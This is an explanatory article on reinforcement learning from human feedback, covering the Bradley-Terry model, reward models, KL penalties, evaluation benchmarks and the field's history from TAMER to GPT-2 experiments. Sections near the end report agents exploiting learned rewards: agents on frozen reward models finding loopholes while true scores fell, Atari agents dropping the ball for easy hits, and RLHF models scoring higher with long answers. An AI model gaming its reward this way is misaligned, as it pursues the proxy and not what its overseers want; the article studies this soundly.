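# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from scalar reward models to direct preference optimisation

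## What training on human preferences involves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and video games, where a person watched two short clips and picked the better one. Since 2019 they have also applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For these models, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely.

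### From a pretrained model to one that answers

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Drawing one token after another produces a whole response. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code to predict the next token. This pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge and fluency, but the result is a model that continues documents. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's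 name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, attribute the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and more pretraining does not remove that difference.

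The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the model to predict these responses token by token, as in pretraining but on much better text. InstructGPT used only about 13,000 prompts for this step. However, somebody has to be able to write the good responses, and the data contain no bad ones, so the model gets no signal about what to avoid. Lambert points out that preference training acts on whole responses and includes negative examples.

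### Why annotators compare instead of grading

Some tasks are easy to judge but nearly impossible to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could steer its joints by hand or write a formula for a good flip, but anyone could tell which of two clips looked more like one, and about an hour of these comparisons was enough. Poems and advice are also easy to judge but hard to demonstrate.

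One reason to have annotators compare answers, rather than give each a mark out of ten, is that people can make fewer mistakes when comparing. In principle, marks carry more information, since they can be sorted to recover the comparisons but can't be recovered from them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this makes marks better in practice. They ran seven tasks on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people each, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger item of a pair. They then converted the numbers into orderings and counted the mistakes. For distances between cities, 46% of the orderings derived from numbers were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. Comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, and people also finished them faster (a median of 84 seconds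 against 305 for the distances).

This is probably because people compare two things directly instead of grading each one. Grades also depend on how generous or harsh each person tends to be, which may change over a session. But a comparison provides only one bit of information, and the same paper shows mathematically that comparisons are better overall only when their noise is low enough. The task closest to judging prose, rating advertising taglines, also had the smallest gap, with 29% disagreement against 31%. The case for comparing chatbot answers is therefore decent, but weaker than it looks from the headline numbers.

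Later work also favours comparisons over direct scores, with qualifications. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) used language models as judges and found that a scale built from pairwise comparisons by five models agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to collect, but comparisons are better for ordering the top contenders.

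A comparison shows which of two outputs is preferred, but not how good either one is. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, warns that a clear winner may still be poor if its rival is very poor. Lambert's *Preference Data* makes the same point about text, where the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

### One prompt, from the choice to a changed model

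Lambert's *Lecture 1* gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter shorter, blue wavelengths more. Answer B mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff" and calls it basically just physics. The annotator picks A. Many interfaces let her record how strongly she prefers it, but developers commonly reduce her response to a binary label before training. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, without her reasons for choosing.

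In the classic form of RLHF a separate network, the reward model, now reads the prompt with one response and outputs a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ(z) gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at 1, about 0.95 at 3 and about 0.27 at −1. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of an annotator picking answer A over answer B is σ(reward of A − reward of B). Training minimises −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected). This loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. Each update therefore raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected answer's. A single choice is weak evidence, since the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with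 each other only about 73% of the time, and the reward model needs many thousands of pairs before its rewards are informative.

The next step trains the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The policy generates new responses to the question about the sky and to thousands of other prompts, and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, PPO, for InstructGPT) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The trained model may never produce answer A word for word, but it will more often name a mechanism and less often refer vaguely to physics.

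Because the reward is only an estimate of what people like, developers do not let the policy chase it without limit. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning, and call it the reference policy, π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y

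Suppose that only two answers, A and B, are possible and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of zero. One that gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 has a divergence of 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. At 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.64. The divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes it, in the 0.8 case from 0.19 to 0.22.

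RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number the developer sets. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and β is 0.5, the untouched policy scores 0.50, the policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 scores 0.70, and the policy that gives A 0.99 scores 0.67. The score falls between 0.8 and 0.99 because the divergence penalty grows by more than the reward. The best policy gives A a probability of about 0.88. With β at 0.1, the best policy would put nearly all its probability on A.

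### Three questions that place every method

Preference pairs can come from the model in training or from other sources. In offline training, the developer works from a fixed set of responses, perhaps written by different models. In online training, the current policy generates the responses as it changes, and either a learned model or people judge them. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering human feedback online improved results and kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The distinction is loose in practice. Lambert notes that practitioners call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from the current family of models, even if the version that wrote it is no longer in use.

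Methods in this field differ in where the compared responses come from, what form the preference model takes, and whether that model is a network separate from the policy. The preference model may give each response a single score, as above, read two responses together, or give each response a vector.

The classic pipeline, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and rejection sampling all use a single score for each response. In the classic pipeline, a separate reward model produces the score, and the policy learns from its own fresh responses. DPO derives the score from the policy's own probabilities and, in its basic form, learns from a fixed dataset. Rejection sampling, the simplest of the three, has the current model generate several responses, keeps those that a separate reward model scores highest, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them.

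### Measuring the results

The most direct test of a trained policy is a human win rate, which is how often people prefer its responses to those of a baseline model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples, so some of the margin came from GPT-3 not being shown the expected format. Annotators who had supplied none of the training data had much the same preferences, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the few people who trained it. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such comparisons at scale. Visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

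Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so most papers on preference training report win rates from a model judge, usually on AlpacaEval 2.0. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge and outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

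The trouble is that such judges like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise or to be detailed, and its win rate against its normal self swung from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with the log-odds of a win as a sum of three terms:

- the general quality of the tested model relative to the baseline
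- the difference in length between the two responses, squashed so that very large differences count for little more than large ones
- the difficulty of the particular instruction

Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the model's win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the swing to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the gain is just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). The correction matters for preference training because the open models that lost the most rank had gone through RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that part of their score came from length. The regression does not remove other biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own style,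 and Dubois and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions.

The natural test of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. Accuracy on held-out human choices has a low ceiling because people disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on choices by the annotators whose data they were trained on and 69.6% on choices by other annotators. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling of popular older test sets at 60 to 70%, and so introduces a benchmark in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Its main sections cover chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning, and guessing scores 50%. The benchmark can also test a policy trained by DPO, scoring each response by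 the log-ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. The best model in the paper reached 89.0% overall, but 76.8% on the harder chat section.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version, and the top score in the paper was 84.1%. One of the six domains, Ties, includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that the reward model does not favour one right answer over another by more than it favours right answers over wrong ones.

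Evidence is mixed on whether reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures and found that accuracy best predicted results after training, with a correlation of 0.77 for its own benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between benchmark score and results when the reward model only picked the best of 16 ready-made responses. But in full PPO training with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. A top-scoring reward model also often failed to improve the policy if the two had started from different base models. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using the best reward model's recipe to train one's own, rather than downloading that model.

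## The Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons

The rule that turns two rewards into a probability of choice is much older than language models. A psychologist, a mathematician interested in chess and two statisticians who worked on taste tests each arrived at a version of it between 1927 and 1952. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, still train reward models with essentially the formula that the mathematician used for chess players.

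### Handwriting, chess and roast pork

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample or a child's drawing. People who compare the same two samples repeatedly do not always pick the same one. To explain this, he supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that people pick whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If one sample wins 95% of the time, the two typical values are far apart, and if it wins 55% of the time, they are close. This inconsistency makes measurement possible because it provides the unit.

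In *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (1929, English translation 2001), Zermelo proposed a way to rank chess players. Counting wins works when all players meet equally often, but it fails when a tournament breaks off early and some have played more games than others. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u, set the probability that A beats B at u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, hardly anyone followed this up for about 25 years, and the statisticians who later rediscovered the formula may not have known of Zermelo's paper. Arpad Elo's chess ratings have the same basis.

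Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952 to deal with a problem in food testing. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quotes two food researchers who called numerical taste scores a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when tasters also tried a better third sample. Tasters also tire quickly, so it helps to give them only two samples at a time. Bradley and Terry used Zermelo's formula and treated each strength as a measure of a product's "worth".

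In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from a general theory of choice. His choice axiom applies to sets of any size and implies that removing an option leaves the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the others unchanged. If people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, then without C they should choose A 62.5% of the time, because 50 to 30 is the same ratio as 62.5 to 37.5. For sets of two, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry model. According to Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences and did not claim it was the correct account of how people choose.

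### The formula and its likelihood

Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score, r = log u. The ratio then becomes a difference:

P(A beats B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The log-odds of a win, log [P / (1 − P)], equal r(A) − r(B).

If three responses have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the second with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and the second beats the third with the same probability. These two probabilities determine the probability that the first beats the third, which is σ(2), or 0.88. The odds are about 2.72 to 1 for each adjacent pair, and odds multiply along a chain, so the first response beats the third at odds of about 7.39 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model, following a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good.

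To estimate the scores, one multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices, assuming that they are independent, and looks for the scores that make the product largest. In practice people maximise its logarithm:

log L = Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over all comparisons

With the sign reversed, this is the reward model loss described earlier. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The estimated worths, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the model predicts that the third would win 62% of the time.

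The likelihood depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so the data cannot determine the zero point. Zermelo made the strengths add up to a constant, and modern statisticians often make the scores average zero. Multiplying all the scores by 2 does change the probabilities, so the unit is not arbitrary in this way. In preference data for language models, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. If a poem written for one prompt gets a reward of 3 and a piece of code written for another gets 1, the poem is not necessarily better.

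The likelihood may also have no maximum at finite scores. If an item has won all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit. Hamilton and colleagues show that this cannot happen if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. Language model data rarely come close to meeting this condition, since many responses appear in only one pair. A reward model computes its scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair can carry over to others.

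### Normal errors and full rankings

The Bradley-Terry model also follows from Thurstone's assumption that impressions of an item vary, but with a different distribution. If the impressions are normally distributed with equal spread for every item, they give Case V, the simplest form of Thurstone's model. Replacing the normal distribution with an extreme-value distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, gives the Bradley-Terry model.

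Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model are hard to tell apart. If response A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73, then A beats C with probability 0.89 under Thurstone's model and 0.88 under Bradley-Terry. It would take several thousand comparisons of A with C to distinguish the two. Bradley reports very similar results from both models in applications, including a study of typewriter carbon papers, and prefers the logistic form largely because it has more extensions.

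The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings, and the two models are the same when there are only two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which people pick the best of all the items, then the best of those left, and so on. Each item's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the items still available. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The first item comes top with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. As Goodman and Nguyen note, Luce's choice axiom and a further postulate about rankings together imply this family of models.

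Modelling rankings therefore requires an assumption that modelling a single pair does not. Suppose annotators like a poem and a joke equally, and someone adds a second poem almost identical to the first. Under Luce's axiom, each option would now get a third of the choices, but it seems more likely that the joke would keep its half and the two poems would share the rest. Later theories of choice took similarity between items into account for reasons like this.

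### Testing the assumptions

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, which strongly restricts the preferences it can represent. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own win probability, but the model derives all 45 from nine free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Models that give each response a vector can represent such cycles, and they include Bradley-Terry as a special case.

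A single score may also predict preferences poorly because the model producing it fails to capture relevant features of the text. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. All scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Adding four features (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and signs of refusal) raised the best result to 0.84. The models with these features still gave each response one score, so the Bradley-Terry form did not cause all of the original shortfall.

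Log-odds may fail to add up even when everybody agrees on the order. Suppose response A′ is a copy of A with an added typo. Annotators pick A over A′ 95% of the time because the typo is the only difference. If A and an unrelated response B are equally popular, the Bradley-Terry model must predict that B also beats A′ 95% of the time. But the typo probably matters much less when the two responses differ in everything else, and the true figure might be 55%.

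Statisticians can check the model by comparing its fitted probabilities with the observed shares. In the taste test with four versions of a product, the model predicted that the second would beat the first about 116 times in 140, and the second won 112 times. The test across all pairs gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model. He writes that it usually fits well in food and consumer testing, and that when it does not, one or more products often have a characteristic that the others lack. Chatbot responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and willingness to answer all at once, so this is less reassuring for them than for four versions of one product.

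The model also assumes the same noise in every comparison. Thurstone allowed each item its own spread, and wrote that nobody should assume equal spreads without an experimental test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example where the spreads differ. Three samples have spreads of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with gaps of 1 between the first two and 1.5 between the last two. People notice each difference 71% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two pairs makes the gaps equal even though the second is 50% larger. For chatbots, this could happen if annotators judge short factual answers consistently but long essays much less consistently.

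The assumed noise distribution matters most when responses are linked only through chains of comparisons. Suppose A beats K 99% of the time, B beats M 88% of the time, M beats K 88% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. On the log-odds scale, A is 4.60 above K and B is 3.98 above K, so A is better. On the scale of the normal distribution, the figures are 2.33 and 2.35, so B is very slightly better. We can't determine from these data which scale is right.

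### Annotators who disagree

Using one set of scores for everyone assumes that annotators differ only by chance. Thurstone thought he could safely extend his law from one observer to a group if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the sample. Chatbot annotators may well be split in this way. Oprea and Bâra note that some value detailed explanations, some favour strict refusals and others like a helpful redirection.

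Bradley and Terry gave an example of this in 1952. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge picked diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second picked it in seven. In the pooled data the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20. These totals seem to show no difference between the diets, since chance alone would produce a gap this large more than half the time. But the judges did have preferences, which pooling cancelled out. A separate test for disagreement between the judges gave a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time.

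Pooling also implicitly applies a voting rule. Zermelo proved that when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the items by total wins. If each annotator has a fixed ranking, an item's total wins count how many rivals each annotator ranks below it, summed over annotators. This is the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

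The Borda winner can lose a majority vote. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its win rates sum to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its win rates sum to 1.4. The fitted model therefore scores B above A and predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A. Without C in the data, the model would score A above B. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer includes.

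*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the unrecorded differences between annotators "hidden context" and proves the link between preference learning and the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) tests the fitted model against standard requirements for voting rules. It proves that, when the reward must be a linear function of the responses' features, the model can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it.

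In the example, a developer might reasonably want B, the Borda winner, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. The stronger objection to the Borda count is that nobody chose it. Annotators think they are reporting a preference and developers think they are estimating a quality, but both are in effect taking part in an election.

### When the order is enough

One reply to these objections is that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that later optimisation only needs a reward that puts responses in the right order.

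Bradley-Terry can recover the correct order of responses even when the noise is not logistic, provided that all annotators share one underlying set of scores, every pair gets equally many comparisons, and win probability always rises with the score gap. A better response is then more likely than a worse one to beat any given rival, so it collects more wins in the long run, and the fitted scores follow total wins. With unbalanced data the fitted order can be wrong, as the chain from A to K shows, and preference datasets for language models are very unbalanced.

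The order of the scores is enough for picking the best of 16 responses, but training with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps between them. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and β at 0.5, a gap of 1 gave the better answer a probability of 0.88 under the best policy. That probability is σ(gap / β), so with the same order, a gap of 2 would give 0.98 and a gap of 0.5 would give 0.73. A developer can tune β to correct a scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is too large for some prompts and too small for others.

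The reply helps little when annotators disagree, because they have no shared ranking for the model to recover. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh their preferences against each other.

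## Learning a reward function from comparisons, 2008 to 2020

Zermelo, Bradley and Terry used fitted scores to rank existing things, such as chess players and pig diets. In reinforcement learning, a fitted score can also serve as the goal of training. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. In a video game, the reward can be the game score. Most tasks have no such score, so a programmer has to write a formula for the reward, and agents can often satisfy the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. Between 2008 and 2020, several groups tried to learn the reward from people's judgements.

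### Marks for actions and rankings of behaviour

Knox and Stone designed *TAMER* (2008) so that people could teach an agent quickly and easily without understanding how it learns. A person watches the agent act and gives it positive or negative marks. The agent fits a model that predicts these marks and takes the action with the highest predicted mark. It ignores the later consequences of its actions, which makes sense if the person has already taken them into account. Because people react with a delay, the method also has to match each mark to the recent action it refers to.

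On Tetris, the agents cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game and learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer. In a follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone had lay users train agents on two tasks with no coded reward.

Researchers began using paired and ranked judgements around 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train robots without relying on a simulator. Their robot demonstrates a behaviour, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, then uses that estimate to build the next candidate. They tested this with one robot in a maze and with two robots interacting. In *APRIL* (2012), they give swarm robotics as an example where the expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate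 the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do.

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) started from a different problem, that numerical rewards are often missing or arbitrary. For example, it's not obvious how many points a medical treatment plan should lose if the patient dies. Their method learns to rank the actions available in a given situation, whereas Akrour and colleagues ranked whole policies. An earlier version, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, 2011), tries out actions, continues the task from each one, and trains a ranking model on the results.

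The closest forerunner of later work is *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Their method shows an expert two short runs from the same starting point and asks which is better. It chooses informative questions to find the policy the expert has in mind with as few questions as possible. However, the expert in their experiments was simulated with their own statistical model, so the results did not show that the method would work with real people.

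All of these tasks were small. Akrour and colleagues used robots with at most four degrees of freedom and, like Wilson and colleagues, relied on hand-designed features.

### Comparing short clips

Agents that learn Atari games from the screen need hundreds or thousands of hours of play, too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore aimed to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. They trained a neural network to predict which behaviour people would choose, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

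Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. The program takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's play and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The reward network trains on the answers so far, and the agent continues with the updated rewards.

The network gives a reward to every time step, but the person judges whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within each clip and used the totals as Bradley-Terry scores:

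P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2)

An Atari clip has 25 steps. If the network gives each step of clip 1 a reward 0.1 higher than the matching step of clip 2, the totals differ by 2.5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 0.92. Training uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". If many preferred clips contain the same event, such as the ball passing the opponent's paddle in Pong, the network learns to give that event a high reward, even though no single choice shows which moment made a clip better.

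"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) makes one change to the Bradley-Terry model. The standard model implies that people almost never pick the worse clip when the gap in reward is large enough, but people make careless mistakes at a fairly constant rate. The modified model therefore treats 10% of answers as random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

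To choose which pairs to show, they trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. The agent's reward was the average of the networks' outputs, after rescaling. They found that choosing pairs this way gave worse results on some tasks than picking them at random.

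In the Atari experiments, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the rate of labelling fell as training went on. Christiano and colleagues removed clues that would have let the agent learn the goal without human help. They blacked out the score, and they hid the end of each game from the agent, since an early end usually means failure.

### What a few hours of choices could teach

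The contractors who compared the clips read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per pair, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, while the computing cost about $25.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human choices between clips nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used a synthetic annotator, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its choices, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This can happen because the learned reward function can also reward behaviour that usually leads up to success, which gives the agent earlier feedback.

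The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic choices, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. The 5,500 human choices per game often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback could not beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, agents did better with human feedback than with the true reward, because annotators gave credit for getting closer to the next car, while the score rises only when the agent overtakes. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the authors supplied the choices for two of the robot tasks, so small differences mean little.

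They then trained three behaviours for which no reward existed. The backflip took 900 choices, moving a two-legged simulated "cheetah" forward on one leg took 800, and keeping the Enduro car level with other cars took about 1,300.

The most important result for later work was that collecting all the comparisons at the beginning worked poorly. The reward network then had only the clumsy play of an untrained agent to learn from, and it learned only part of the goal. As the agent improved, it reached situations for which the network had no data. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same movements. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

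Other tests supported using clips and comparisons. Single frames gave much less information per question, since people need some time to understand even a short scene. On the robot tasks, a network that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted each clip's true total reward, because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### Adding demonstrations

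In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and comparisons supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Their agent therefore first imitated recordings of an expert game tester, then improved through comparisons. In some runs, the program also generated extra training pairs by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the early agent.

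They also dropped the ensemble, because it did no better than random selection and slowed training, and used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The change of algorithm mattered a lot. Without demonstrations, their agents scored about 3,000 on Beamrider, compared with 10,000 for the agents of Christiano and colleagues, but about 1,600 on Enduro, compared with zero for the earlier agents. A poor result in this kind of experiment can therefore come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward.

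The experiments covered nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, mostly from a synthetic annotator. Comparisons alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, but adding demonstrations did. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining both kinds of feedback beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, but in every game except Private Eye according to its detailed results.

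On three games, agents learned what the human annotators rewarded but did worse than with the synthetic annotator, because the humans rewarded the wrong things. On Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. On Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could win their approval by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

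A perfectly consistent annotator causes a different problem. It gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100, so a single comparison doesn't show how large the difference is. Thurstone used people's inconsistency as his unit of measurement, but a synthetic annotator is never inconsistent. The reward network can learn the size of a difference only if its training data happens to include comparisons that link the two amounts through intermediate ones. This partly explains why agents in Seaquest undervalued bringing divers to the surface compared with shooting enemies.

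Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model is safe to reuse. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained with a reward model that was still improving. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their actual score fell sharply. They had found loopholes that the original agent had never found, or that annotators had closed during training by voting against them. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this kind only when the reward model was frozen.

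### The first experiments on text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) moved the method from games to language. They argued that people express complicated values in words, so reward learning has to work on language before it can be useful for real tasks. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

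Ziegler and colleagues gave each response a single reward instead of summing rewards over time steps. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that output a number, because scoring text requires language understanding. They trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, and the original language model served as the reference policy. Annotators picked the best of four texts, so each reading of the prompt covered more options than a pair would. The loss therefore followed Luce's choice axiom for sets of four instead of the Bradley-Terry model for pairs. An earlier version had asked annotators for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as annotators got used to the improving model.

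In the first two tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book in a style that was either positive or vividly descriptive. After training on only 5,000 human choices, annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Results were also no different when annotators chose among samples from the original model alone rather than from the policy as it changed.

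A bug showed how well the method could optimise for the wrong thing. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The penalty still kept the text fluent, but training now favoured whatever annotators liked least. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce nothing else.

The other two tasks were summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarising posts on Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for these tasks. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries to those written by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news.

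These figures make the model look better than it was, because it mostly copied. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, although it skipped greetings and other preamble. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers". Annotators slightly preferred an even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news ones.

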